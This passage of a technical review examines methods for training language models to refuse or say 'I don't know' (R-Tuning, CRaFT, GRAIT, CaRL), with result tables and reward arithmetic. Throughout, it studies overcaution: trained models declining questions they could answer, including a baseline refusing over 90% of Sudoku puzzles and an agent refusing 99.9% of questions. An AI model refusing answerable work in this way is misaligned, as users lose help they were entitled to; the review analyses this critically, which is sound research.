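| Grok, banking | 25 | 5 | 19 | 1 |

For the coding agent, most labels based on a single failure would be on tasks it never solved in eight runs. The 35 tasks with mixed results would add between 4 and 31 labels, depending on how often it solved each one. For Gemini and Grok, more than three quarters of the tasks had mixed results, so a single failure would be very little evidence of what those two models can do, and the label would depend largely on which run the developers kept.

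### Can't do it with what?

Even a well-measured success rate applies only to the conditions of the test. A model that failed a task may solve it with more time to reason, a better prompt or another tool, but the label "I can't" doesn't specify the conditions under which it failed.

*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) lists results for GPT-5.6 Sol on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks done through text commands. The model succeeded in 80.8% of tasks at its medium setting and 86.0% at its high setting. On tasks that involved cleaning an object, the rate rose from 64.3% to 76.6%, so some "can't" labels from the medium setting would be wrong at the high one. Success on heating tasks, however, fell by about two points at the high setting.

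The prompt can make a larger difference. In Ding's experiments, GPT-4o solved 13.7% of the WebArena tasks when it received only the task, and 28.4% when the prompt also included eight relabelled attempts as examples. Its weights were the same in both cases. If developers had collected its failures with the shorter prompt, the model would have solved some of those failed tasks once they added the examples. These would make up at least 14.7% of all the tasks, apart from chance variation between runs.

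Breaking a task into parts can also help. *MOOSE-Star*, which trains models to propose scientific hypotheses, reports that problems a model would almost never solve in one step can become more manageable when the search for ideas is a separate step.

It isn't always clear whether a change in conditions explains why a model solved a task. Nguyen also tested six versions of an agent built on a larger Gemma 4 model. On 25 of 70 tasks, some versions succeeded and others failed. Each version solved between 37 and 44 tasks, and Nguyen detected no overall difference between any two versions. Some of those 25 mixed results may therefore be due to luck rather than the agent's design.

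A more accurate label would mention the conditions, as in "I can't solve this with the tools I have". That would fairly describe the tasks that Cheng and colleagues made impossible by removing the necessary tools. But a model trained on such sentences would have to learn to stop saying this when it gets the tools back. Labels can also become outdated because the model improves during training.

### When luck decides the outcome

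Hindsight relabelling is known to be biased when the same action can lead to different results. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that can reach its destination by a long, safe route or by a short one with a 75% chance of getting stuck.

Hindsight relabelling turns the 75 failures into successes at reaching the place where the robot got stuck. Only the 25 lucky runs produce relabelled examples with the real destination as the goal, so the robot overestimates its chances on the short route and learns to take it. Schramm and colleagues call this survivorship bias and compare it to learning to run red lights.

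In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) give a more extreme example, in which one action sends the agent to a random place and freezes it there. Wherever the agent lands, hindsight relabelling treats the jump as a good way to get there, so the agent learns to jump every time. They also prove that the bias disappears if an action always has the same result in the same situation and the agent can reach every goal from every starting point.

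Arithmetic has no luck of this kind. A calculation that comes to 141 will come to 141 every time, so hindsight relabelling can safely change the target to 141. But luck still affects whether the model thinks of the right calculation, and "I can't solve this" is a statement about the model, not the arithmetic. Refusal relabelling can therefore produce false labels even where hindsight relabelling is unbiased.

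Selecting which attempts to keep can also bias the data in the opposite direction. If a model solves a task nine times out of ten and the developers keep all ten attempts, the training data contain nine solutions and one refusal, which fairly reflects the model's ability. If they keep only the failure, the data contain only a refusal, and the task looks impossible. This is an inference from how the bias arises in the two robotics papers, neither of which tested refusals.

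Agents can also fail for reasons outside their control. Ding classified 25.4% of failures on ToolBench, a test that uses real online services, as tool errors, compared with 4.2% on WebArena. Ding attributed the difference to unreliable services. Labelling one of these attempts "can't" would teach the model that a task is beyond its ability when the service was down. Developers who relabel failures as refusals would need to remove such cases first, or rerun them when the service is working.

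## What happens when "I don't know" is taught by supervised fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning a model on "I don't know" makes it decline many questions it can't answer, but also many it can. Researchers documented both effects within months of the first well-known method, which appeared in late 2023. Later methods choose the refusal examples more carefully, but they mostly still lose some right answers in reducing the number of wrong ones.

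### The 2023 recipe

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argued that ordinary fine-tuning teaches models to guess, because it supplies an answer to every question, including questions about facts the model never learned. Their remedy starts from the model's own mistakes:

1. Ask the model every question in the training set.
2. Separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong.
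3. Keep the correct answers to the first group, and replace the answers to the second with a phrase such as "I don't know".
4. Fine-tune the model on both groups together.

Step 3 is milder in the paper's main version, which keeps the correct answer in every example and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. The model therefore still learns from the answers to questions it got wrong. But Zhang and colleagues also tested replacing the answers, and later work mostly builds on that version.

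One test used LLaMA-7B, a small open model, and simple factual questions such as where a person was born. After training with replaced answers, the model answered 44% of the test questions and got 86% of those right, so it answered 38% of all questions correctly and 6% incorrectly. The same model fine-tuned on correct answers alone got 64% right and 36% wrong.

Before any training, the model got only about 11% of the declined questions right. The model fine-tuned on correct answers must have got at least 35% of those same questions right, since its total score would otherwise have been lower. Some of that gain may come from learning the answer format the test required. Either way, the refusal labels were based on what the model could do before training, and training could have improved that.

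### What the first models lost

Two months later, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, measured the downside more directly. They asked Llama-2-7b-chat each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, ten times, and counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. For every other question, the training data contained a reply beginning "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge".

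By this rule, the original model knew the answers to 45.05% of the test questions. After fine-tuning, it answered 28.57% correctly. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches not used in the training, the figures were 24.65% and 15.93%.

Later papers quote these numbers as falls in accuracy, but the "before" figures leave out questions the model got right only some of the time. Another team measured the model's ordinary accuracy on the same TriviaQA questions at 54.0%, so the real loss was probably larger.

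The researchers also trained the model on labels made from the failures of two other models, Mistral and Baichuan. The table shows the results per 100 TriviaQA questions.

| Source of the labels | Right | Wrong | Declined, not known | Declined, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 28.6 | 6.0 | 46.2 | 19.2 |
| Mistral | 18.4 | 3.3 | 50.7 | 27.7 |
| Baichuan | 8.9 | 1.7 | 53.1 | 36.4 |

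The last column shows underattempting by almost any standard, because the original model had answered those questions correctly all ten times. The fine-tuned model declined 43% of them even with its own labels, and 81% with Baichuan's. Both sets of labels from other models contained more refusals, and those refusals also matched this model's knowledge less well, so the experiment doesn't show how much each problem contributed to the increase.

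Under a rule that requires ten right answers out of ten, a question the model gets right nine times in ten is labelled "I don't know". Declining such a question makes sense only if a wrong answer is at least nine times as bad as a right answer is good. Cheng and colleagues found that stricter rules raised their "truthful" score, which counts right answers and refusals of questions labelled unknown. But stricter rules also label more questions unknown, so part of the improvement comes from how the score is defined. Under the strictest rule, a model that declined every question would score 55%.

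Larger models did better. Llama-2-70b-chat declined known questions in 10.8% of cases, compared with 19.2% for the 7b model. Researchers usually keep the saved version of a model that best fits the validation data, but that version of the 70b model tended to refuse many questions it knew, so they kept the last one instead.

Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. In a further experiment, the correct answer was preferred to "I don't know" for known questions, and "I don't know" was preferred to a wrong answer for unknown ones. Training the model explicitly against refusing known questions recovered much of the loss in right answers, which rose on TriviaQA from 28.6% to 39.3%, but refusals of unknown questions fell from 46.2% to 38.6%.

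### Two explanations for the lost answers

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, proposed two causes, which they call static conflict and dynamic conflict.

Static conflict means that similar questions receive opposite labels. A model represents each question internally as a long list of numbers, and similar questions have similar lists. Suppose a model correctly names the capital of one small country but gets its neighbour's wrong. Fine-tuning then trains it to answer the first question and refuse the second, although their internal representations are almost the same. The model can easily learn to refuse the first question too.

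The researchers argue that correctness is a poor guide here because it can change abruptly. A tiny difference between two questions may change the model's top answer. The model's certainty, meaning how strongly it favours one answer over others, changes more gradually. Sorting the examples by certainty as well as correctness therefore puts fewer similar questions in different groups.

Dynamic conflict means that the model learns during training while its labels stay fixed. To measure this, the researchers gave LLaMA3-8B a short "rehearsal" on 1,000 questions it already answered well, then tested it again. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, correctness rose on 3,571 (69%) of the 5,175 questions where it had started below one half.

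That figure overstates how much the model learned. Correctness on MMLU was the probability the model gave to the right letter, so a rise from 0.20 to 0.21 counted as an improvement. Only about 13% of the questions that started at one half or above improved. The same pattern would appear if rehearsal had only made the model spread its probability more evenly over the four letters. On TriviaQA, where the model had to produce the answer, rehearsal improved only 12% to 23% of the low-scoring questions.

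### Filtering the labels

The team's method, CRaFT, tries to remove both kinds of conflict before training:

1. Measure the model's correctness and certainty on every question. For open questions, correctness is the share of right answers in ten attempts, and certainty is how similar the ten answers are to one another.
2. Run the rehearsal on a copy of the model and measure how correctness changes.
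3. Treat questions above a correctness threshold as candidates for an ordinary answer.
4. Treat questions below the threshold as candidates for "I don't know" only if correctness fell during the rehearsal. Discard the rest.
5. Keep the answer candidates with the highest certainty and the refusal candidates with the lowest.
6. Train the original model on what remains.

These rules have side effects. Step 5 favours questions the model is unsure about, so a question it gets wrong with great confidence is unlikely to receive a refusal label, even though such mistakes are the most likely to mislead a user. Step 4 has an odder effect. If the model fails an open question ten times out of ten, its correctness is already zero and can't fall, so the published rule, taken literally, discards every such question and gives the refusals to questions the model sometimes gets right.

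The table shows results for LLaMA3-8B on TriviaQA. The last two columns, in points per 100 questions, apply the earlier sections' penalty for wrong answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0 | 33.6 | −66.0 |
| Original model, told it may say "I don't know" | 53.9 | 20.8 | 25.3 | 33.1 | −29.3 |
| Fine-tuned without refusals | 55.0 | 38.1 | 6.9 | 16.9 | −97.4 |
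| Plain recipe | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 | 32.2 | −7.4 |
| CRaFT | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 | 32.6 | −0.1 |

CRaFT raised the Truthful Helpfulness Score from 18.8 with the plain recipe to 21.5, but it didn't recover the lost answers and gave slightly fewer correct ones than the plain recipe. At λ = 1 the original model scores best, and at λ = 4 CRaFT does about as well as a model that never answers.

Refusal labels account for only part of the loss. Fine-tuning without any refusals lowered accuracy from 66.8% to 55.0%. The original model's 66.8% also came from a prompt that didn't offer "I don't know" as an option, while the prompts for the other four rows did. Adding that option, without any training, cut the original model's accuracy to 53.9%. The plain recipe scored 8.5 points below that figure, and CRaFT scored 10.4 points below it.

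On MMLU, the filtering made the model much more cautious. With the plain recipe, it got 63.9% of questions right and 21.6% wrong; with CRaFT, it got 53.3% right and 9.6% wrong. CRaFT therefore reduced right answers by nearly as much (10.6 points) as wrong ones (12 points). Zhu and colleagues present the method as a remedy for over-refusal, but in all four of their tests on the type of question used in training, it produced fewer right answers than the plain recipe.

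### Four refusals for every answer

The plain recipe and CRaFT trained on the same mixture of four refusals for every answer, which for TriviaQA meant about 8,000 refusals and 2,000 answers. LLaMA3-8B's correctness was below one half on only 48% of the TriviaQA training questions, so failures made up about half of the original questions but four fifths of the training examples.

A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that the model can recognise a type of question but can't tell which questions of that type it will get right. It fails a share q of them. The four-to-one mixture makes each failure about 4.25 times as likely as each success to enter the training data, compared with drawing questions at random. The share of refusals among the training examples of that type is then

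4.25q / (4.25q + 1 − q).

This is above one half whenever q is above about 0.19. A model that fits the data well and gives its most probable reply will therefore decline a type of question it fails only 25% of the time. The mixture works much like a penalty of λ = 4.25 for wrong answers, though nobody chose it. This fits the table above, where the two refusal-trained models beat the other three at λ = 4 but not at λ = 1.

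Actual training doesn't follow the formula exactly. Trained on the same mixture with the plain recipe, the model declined only 14.5% of MMLU questions, but in later experiments a fine-tuned baseline refused 95% of Sudoku puzzles.

### Does better selection help?

A follow-up, *GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), selects refusal examples by their gradients, which describe how training on each example would move the model's weights. It keeps the examples whose effect is most typical of refusals, then gives extra weight to those that encourage refusal more on questions the model failed than on questions it got right.

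For this comparison, the team trained every method with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The earlier TriviaQA experiment had changed all the weights. With LoRA, the plain recipe raised LLaMA3-8B's right answers on TriviaQA from 45.4% to 56.6%, but wrong answers also rose, from 13.2% to 28.3%. The model gave more right answers mainly because it refused less often.

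GRAIT got 55.3% right and 18.3% wrong. It scored 37.0 at λ = 1, compared with 33.6 for the original model, although its accuracy was 11.5 points lower. So careful selection can make refusal training worthwhile at a moderate penalty.

The choice of which answered examples to train on also mattered a great deal. On MMLU, GRAIT got 50.4% right and 6.9% wrong when trained on the answered examples the model had found easiest, and 64.0% right and 25.3% wrong when trained on those near the borderline. Borderline examples preserved more answers but made it harder for the model to learn when to refuse.

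The researchers conclude that over-refusal "can only be alleviated, but not completely eliminated". They compared how strongly each refusal example encouraged the model to refuse questions it had failed and questions it had answered correctly. The two effects had a correlation of 0.886, so the examples that best taught the model to refuse questions it had failed also tended to make it refuse more of the questions it could answer.

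Other recent methods divide questions less sharply into known and unknown. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a method that samples several answers to each question and adjusts the strength of training according to how often they are right. It also trains the model to produce a special "I don't know" marker, but only where the model's knowledge is insufficient. The method therefore treats a question the model answers correctly six times in ten differently from one it answers correctly every time.

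*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes a version of this fine-tuning method for models that look things up. The training prompt includes retrieved documents, and the label is a refusal if the model, working with retrieval, lacks the knowledge to answer.

*Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares several ways of matching training data to a model's knowledge. The Recall Rewrite variant refused ordinary factual questions most often, and it also caught unanswerable questions most often. As with the robot planners, a general tendency to decline could produce both results.

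The order of training can also matter. Son and colleagues trained models on both knowledge refusals and safety refusals, using CRaFT for the knowledge refusals. Training on safety refusals first substantially reduced general ability and the number of correct answers, while training on knowledge refusals first preserved both. A developer who adds "I don't know" examples to a model that has already had safety training is using the riskier order.

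### Tracing abstention to single examples

Ordinary training data also affect how readily a model abstains, even if nobody has deliberately added refusals. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to find the individual examples responsible. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more, to study abstention on 300 questions that mostly had no known answer or rested on a false premise.

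In one example with a predicted strengthening effect, the prompt was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the reply was a refusal to give one for a fictional character. In an example with a predicted weakening effect, the prompt was a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know?", and the reply was a confident comparison.

The researchers selected 1,600 examples, 2.5% of the training data, from either end of the ranking. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their replies, and retrained four small models from scratch after each change. Deleting and reweighting had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the replies as refusals consistently increased abstention, and rewriting them as statements of willingness to help reduced it.

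The table gives percentages for OLMo2-7B, the largest of the four models.

| Examples rewritten as refusals | Unanswerable questions declined | Refusals that were correct | Correct choices between answering and declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 77.0 | 70.1 |
| 1,600 at random | 50.2 | 72.7 | 69.5 |
| 1,600 predicted to strengthen abstention | 59.7 | 70.7 | 70.2 |
| 1,600 predicted to weaken abstention | 63.3 | 67.7 | 70.0 |

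Rewriting a small number of replies can thus change a model's behaviour considerably, and it matters which replies are rewritten. But the last column hardly changes, because the model declined many more unanswerable questions and also about as many additional questions that it should have answered. Luo and colleagues describe these unwarranted refusals as a minor penalty because their combined measure of the middle two columns improved. The penalty would be larger for a user who asks mostly answerable questions.

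Refusals increased most on the types of unanswerable question used to select the examples, and much less on questions that left out necessary details. Rewriting replies as refusals also lowered the smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 38.7% to 36.2%. Rewriting them as offers to help had a similar effect, lowering accuracy to between 36.1% and 37.1%. The small loss in mathematics therefore seems to come from replacing useful answers with stock sentences, whether or not those sentences are refusals.

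## What happens when failures become refusals during reinforcement learning?

Refusal labels made before training can go out of date as the model improves. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps making new attempts, so each label can come from a recent failure. The most direct test of this approach is CaRL (Capability-aligned Reinforcement Learning), which Guan and colleagues used to train a model on Countdown puzzles. It removed most wrong answers and few right ones. But Guan and colleagues do not report testing whether the model could have solved the puzzles it declined.

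### How the models behaved before training

In a pilot study, Guan and colleagues gave five models, from Qwen3-8B to DeepSeek-V3.2, Countdown puzzles with three to eight numbers. Without instructions about refusing, only DeepSeek expressed doubt, and it did so less than 1% of the time. When the researchers encouraged the models to admit when a puzzle was beyond them, DeepSeek and the largest Qwen model began to refuse some puzzles, but gpt-oss-120b still refused none. On the hardest puzzles, more than 80% of the hopeless attempts still happened despite the instruction.

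Between 57% and 68% of the failures were plausible solutions with a hidden mistake. For one puzzle, a model had to make 17 from 8, 12, 74, 88, 74, 67, 10 and 6. It proposed (67 − (8 × 6 + 12 / 6)) + (74 − 74) × (88 − 10), which equals 17 but uses the 6 twice. The model then checked the numbers one by one and concluded that it had used each once. In another 30% to 40% of failures, the model kept trying new combinations without ever saying it couldn't find a solution. The rest were loops of repeated text.

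The researchers also compared Qwen3-32B's refusals with its ability, counting a puzzle as solvable if the model solved it more than half the time. The model attempted an unsolvable puzzle in 20% of cases and refused a solvable one in 3.4%. The researchers emphasise that overconfidence was therefore six times as common as needless refusal.

That ratio depends on how many hard puzzles are in the test, so the results by difficulty are more informative. On the easiest puzzles, the model declined every puzzle it couldn't solve and none that it could. On the hardest, it declined only 30% of the puzzles it couldn't solve and 10% of those it could. Since the model refused nothing without encouragement, these figures presumably come from the runs with the added instruction. The model therefore underattempted somewhat before any refusal training, and did so most on the hard puzzles.

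### Adding a refusal for every failure

CaRL's reward of +1, 0 and −1 is not new, since Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, had already used it for factual questions. The new part is Hindsight Refusal Augmentation, which supplies refusals for a model that rarely produces its own. For each puzzle, training works as follows:

1. The model makes 16 attempts, and a program grades them.
2. The program copies each wrong attempt, ending the copy with "Sorry, I cannot solve this problem" and the model's short summary instead of an answer.
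3. The edited copy receives a reward of 0 and joins the original attempt, which keeps its −1.
4. Training compares every reward with the average of the enlarged group.

The original and the copy share the same reasoning and differ only in how they end. The refusal always earns one point more than the false answer, so the model learns to admit failure after that reasoning. This is reasonable, because the reasoning did end in a wrong answer. But the model might have found a solution with another thousand words of search, and the comparison doesn't reward it for continuing.

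### When does training favour the refusals?

The effect on a puzzle depends on how often the model solves it. Suppose the model makes G attempts, of which k are right and the other G − k are wrong. The method adds G − k refusals, so the group now has G + (G − k) = 2G − k members. Their rewards add up to k − (G − k) = 2k − G, because the refusals contribute nothing. The average reward is therefore

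(2k − G) / (2G − k).

A refusal earns 0, so it is above the average only when the average is negative, which happens when k is less than G/2. The table below shows the results for 16 attempts. The last three columns show how far the reward for each kind of attempt is above or below the group's average.

| Attempts solved | Refusals added | Average reward | Right answer | Refusal | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
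| 0 | 16 | −0.50 | none | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 12 | −0.29 | +1.29 | +0.29 | −0.71 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | +1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 12 | 4 | +0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 | −1.40 |

Training makes the model more likely to refuse a puzzle it solves 4 times in 16 and less likely to refuse one it solves 12 times in 16. Training has no direct effect on refusals for a puzzle the model solves 8 times in 16.

The calculation assumes that the model produces no refusals of its own, that every failure gets exactly one added refusal, and that each member of the group counts equally. If the model sometimes refuses, the rule becomes that training reinforces refusals when wrong answers outnumber right ones. The usual version of this algorithm divides by the spread of the rewards, which changes the size of the numbers but not their signs.

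So CaRL does not penalize the model for trying a puzzle it usually solves. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive the same threshold of one half for this reward when no refusals are added. Hindsight Refusal Augmentation changes how many refusals the model learns from, but not the threshold.

The biggest change is on puzzles the model never solves. In ordinary training, the model learns nothing from 16 wrong attempts because they all earn −1. With the added copies, it learns to refuse.

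The copies also weaken the signal from rare successes. Suppose the model solves a puzzle once in 16 attempts. The reward for that success is 1.88 above the average without added refusals, but 1.45 above it with them. Pan and colleagues saw a related effect when they raised the reward for abstaining on hard questions. This raised the group's average reward, so right answers stood out less, and accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%.

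CaRL could also push the model towards refusing if it can't tell easy puzzles from hard ones. If the model solves one puzzle 4 times in 16 and another 12 times in 16, it is right half the time overall. The harder puzzle supplies 12 refusals, each 0.29 above average, for a total of about 3.4. The easier one supplies only 4, each 0.40 below average, for a total of 1.6. The push towards refusing is therefore about twice as strong as the push against it, even though answering and refusing are worth the same on average. Refusals that the model produced equally often on both puzzles would cancel out. This follows from the arithmetic, but Guan and colleagues did not test it.

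Developers who want a threshold other than one half face another difficulty, because dividing by the spread of the rewards can cancel the penalty they chose, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action*. When a group contains one answer and the rest are refusals, the size of the penalty drops out of the calculation, and any λ works like λ = 1. This doesn't affect CaRL, which already uses λ = 1, but a developer who set λ = 4 for a medical assistant could end up with a model much more willing to answer than intended.

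### The model did not choose these refusals

Reinforcement learning normally uses text that the model produced, so each kind of reply appears about as often as the model would give it. Adding refusals changes these proportions. Even if the model refuses only once in a thousand attempts, refusals may make up half of the group. Adding them also changes the average reward. If the model fails all 16 attempts, its own average is −1, but the enlarged group's average is −0.5.

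The model writes most of each added refusal, including the failed reasoning and the closing summary, but the program supplies the one fixed sentence in which the model gives up.

The standard correction weights each text by the probability that the model would have produced it, divided by the probability that its actual source would. The program inserts its sentence every time, so the second probability is 1 and the weight is the model's own probability of refusing in those words. This is close to zero at first, so the model would learn almost nothing from the added refusals. Guan and colleagues don't include this correction in their training procedure. Without it, the inserted sentence works much like a supervised example in the middle of reinforcement learning, so CaRL could share some of the weaknesses of fine-tuning on "I don't know".

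Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested reinforcement learning with borrowed text in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*. For each mathematics problem, they combined seven of the model's own attempts with one solution from a stronger model. In the simplest version, the model's attempts became similar to one another much faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning. Training reinforced the parts of the borrowed solutions to which the model already assigned high probability and neglected the unfamiliar parts. Yan and colleagues reduced the problem by giving unlikely words more weight in training.

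Their borrowed texts were correct solutions, so even hasty imitation could be useful, whereas the borrowed text in CaRL is a refusal. If the model's attempts became less varied in the same way, it would try fewer approaches before giving up, but the published results don't show whether this happened.

### Results on Countdown

Guan and colleagues made their puzzles with Reasoning Gym, a library of more than 100 puzzle generators with automatic checkers (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, *REASONING GYM*, 2025). They used 1,000 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles at each of three levels, with four, six and eight numbers. The two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, each answered every test puzzle eight times.

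The researchers compared CaRL with three other kinds of training. Standard reinforcement learning gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. A second version used CaRL's reward without the added refusals. For the supervised baseline, they fine-tuned the model on a fixed set of correct solutions and valid refusals. The table gives percentages of all answers, except in the last column, which gives the score per 100 answers with a penalty of λ = 1.

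| | Right | Wrong | Declined | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B**, original | 59.7 | 26.4 | 13.9 | 33.3 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 64.1 | 35.6 | 0.3 | 28.5 |
| CaRL's reward, no added refusals | 62.7 | 36.8 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| Supervised baseline | 59.1 | 5.7 | 35.2 | 53.5 |
| CaRL | 61.0 | 1.8 | 37.2 | 59.2 |
| **Qwen3-14B**, original | 63.3 | 28.9 | 7.9 | 34.4 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 56.4 | 41.4 | 2.2 | 15.0 |
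| CaRL's reward, no added refusals | 68.2 | 7.2 | 24.6 | 61.0 |
| Supervised baseline | 63.1 | 5.6 | 31.3 | 57.6 |
| CaRL | 67.3 | 0.3 | 32.5 | 67.0 |

CaRL almost eliminated wrong answers. On the 8B model, refusals rose from 13.9% to 37.2%, while accuracy rose by 1.3 points. If the model had picked the additional puzzles to refuse at random, accuracy would have dropped sharply. The share of failures that weren't refusals also fell, from 65.5% to 7.0%, though refusing every puzzle would reduce that share to zero.

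The added refusals made a large difference to the 8B model, which almost stopped refusing when it was trained with the same reward but without them. Guan and colleagues write that untrained models never refuse and so have no refusals to learn from. But in their own results, the original 8B model declined 13.9% of the puzzles. The original 14B model declined 7.9%, yet it learned to refuse often without any added refusals. The pilot study and the main test may have used different prompts, which would explain the conflicting refusal rates, but not why the 14B model learned to refuse more than the 8B model despite having fewer refusals to learn from.

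Wei and colleagues also added no refusals when they trained Llama3.1-8B on factual questions with retrieved documents, using the same rewards of +1, 0 and −1. On one test set, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The original model already abstained on about 8% of those questions, and those few refusals were enough for the training to work.

Countdown was also a favourable place to try CaRL. The collapse to refusal that Che and colleagues analyse can happen only if a model would lose points by answering everything, and the original 8B model gave more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones. The outcome was much worse in *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), where a search agent that received a reward of 0.05 for refusing and no penalty for wrong answers ended up refusing 99.9% of questions.

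### Results on Sudoku

Guan and colleagues tested whether the models would give up on unfamiliar problems by giving them 100 Sudoku puzzles, which need much longer reasoning than Countdown. None of the models had trained on Sudoku in these experiments.

The refusal rates printed for Sudoku are inconsistent with the other figures in the same table. For the 8B model after CaRL, the printed rate is 36.6%, but the accuracy and half-credit scores imply 30.6%. The table below uses the implied rates.

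| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B**, original | 46.9 | 47.5 | 5.6 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 43.3 | 48.4 | 8.4 |
| CaRL's reward, no added refusals | 44.6 | 47.6 | 7.8 |
| Supervised baseline | 0 | 4.8 | 95.3 |
| CaRL | 46.3 | 23.1 | 30.6 |
| **Qwen3-14B**, original | 50.8 | 39.6 | 9.6 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 43.6 | 47.0 | 9.4 |
| CaRL's reward, no added refusals | 48.4 | 41.0 | 10.6 |
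| Supervised baseline | 0 | 9.5 | 90.5 |
| CaRL | 44.9 | 19.6 | 35.5 |

The supervised baseline is the clearest case of a model that stopped trying. It looked almost as good as CaRL on Countdown, but on Sudoku it declined more than 90% of the puzzles and solved none, although the original models had solved about half.

Refusals may not be the whole explanation, because the 14B version still answered 9.5% of the time (about 76 answers) and every answer was wrong. It may have attempted only the puzzles it was worst at, or the training may have damaged its ability to solve Sudoku or to write out a grid correctly. Making it attempt the puzzles it declined would help distinguish these explanations.

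Guan and colleagues conclude that supervised learning made the model memorise a pattern, while reinforcement learning taught it where its limits are. But the supervised baseline's learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's weights, was 80 times as high as the one used for reinforcement learning. With a lower rate, the baseline might have kept more of its Sudoku ability.

The results from Wei and colleagues still support the general direction. They compared supervised "I don't know" training with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B, using four sets of factual questions without retrieved documents. On average, the supervised version got 9.8% right and 11.3% wrong, while the reinforcement learning version got 18.6% right and 12.9% wrong. Reinforcement learning therefore gave nearly twice as many right answers, with an increase of only 1.6 percentage points in wrong ones.

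CaRL did far better than the supervised baseline on Sudoku. The 8B model's refusals rose by 25 percentage points, while its wrong answers fell by 24 points and its right answers by only 0.6. The 14B model's refusals rose by 26 points, while its wrong answers fell by 20 and its right answers by 5.9.

The 14B model lost nearly one right answer for every four new refusals, but the refusals may not be the cause. Standard reinforcement learning lowered the same model's Sudoku score by 7.1 points without making it refuse more often, so training on Countdown may have worsened its Sudoku solving for reasons unrelated to refusal. With only 100 puzzles, chance may also account for part of either drop.

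### Results on general questions

Guan and colleagues also tested the 8B model on AIME 2024 (competition math problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Refusal rates can again be calculated from the accuracy and half-credit scores.

| | Right before | Right after CaRL | Declined after CaRL | Change in length of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 75.4% | 74.6% | 8% | −16% |
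| GPQA | 59.9% | 58.3% | 19% | −25% |

Before training, the model had declined almost no questions on either test, so training on number puzzles made it refuse science questions too. It lost very few correct answers. On AIME, where it answered each of the 30 problems eight times, the drop was about two out of 240 answers.

On GPQA, the model declined 19% of the questions, but its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. That drop is surprisingly small, because the questions have four options and random guesses on the declined ones would have earned nearly 5 points. The model may have improved on the other questions, or it may have declined questions on which it usually did worse than guessing. Chance could also explain the gap between 1.5 and 5 points.

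The replies became shorter, which Guan and colleagues count as a gain in efficiency. On eight-number Countdown puzzles, CaRL's replies were also shorter, by 13%, than those of a model trained with the same reward but without added refusals. Shorter replies are a benefit if the model drops hopeless searches sooner, but replies would also get shorter if it stopped searching too early.

### Could the model have solved what it declined?

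The paper's showcase refusal is the Countdown puzzle with the target 151, which does have a solution. In its reply, the trained model reported "extensive exploration" and offered an expression worth 89 as its closest attempt. Guan and colleagues call 89 "the closest achievable value" and present the reply as evidence that the model can judge whether a puzzle is solvable. But addition and subtraction alone get within 2 of the target:

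99 + 65 + 8 + 90 + 44 − 68 − 52 − 37 = 149.

The model searched poorly and honestly reported that it had failed. Refusing may still have been the right choice, because the original 8B model failed more than 65% of eight-number puzzles and may have solved this one less than half the time.

The pilot study used the right measure, the share of solvable puzzles that a model declines. Guan and colleagues report this share for Qwen3-32B before training but not for the models they trained with CaRL. They also don't report a forced-answer test.

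On Countdown, the 8B model reached 64.1% accuracy with standard reinforcement learning and 61.0% with CaRL. If the CaRL model could solve as many puzzles as the standard one when made to answer, it would get roughly 3 of every 37 declined puzzles right, so declining them would be sensible on average. But 3% of the 300 test puzzles is about nine, and these could be puzzles that the model had learned to solve reliably and then declined.

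*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reports the missing test for a different model that had also learned to abstain. The researchers blocked the words that began an abstention, so the model had to attempt every task. On a mixed set of tasks, it failed 86% of those it would have declined, compared with 58% of all tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the figures were 99% and 85%. So the model mostly declined tasks it would have failed. The test would be easy to run on CaRL, because nearly all its refusals begin with the same few words.

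Another way to look for lost attempts is to compare refusals with how often the model solved each problem before training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) does this for a small Qwen model on GSM8K, using rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. With an answering threshold of about 0.75, the model declined 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts, and 1% of the rest. With a penalty about three times as large, it declined even some problems it had solved in all eight attempts.

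## Why can a model trained with a refusal option end up refusing everything?

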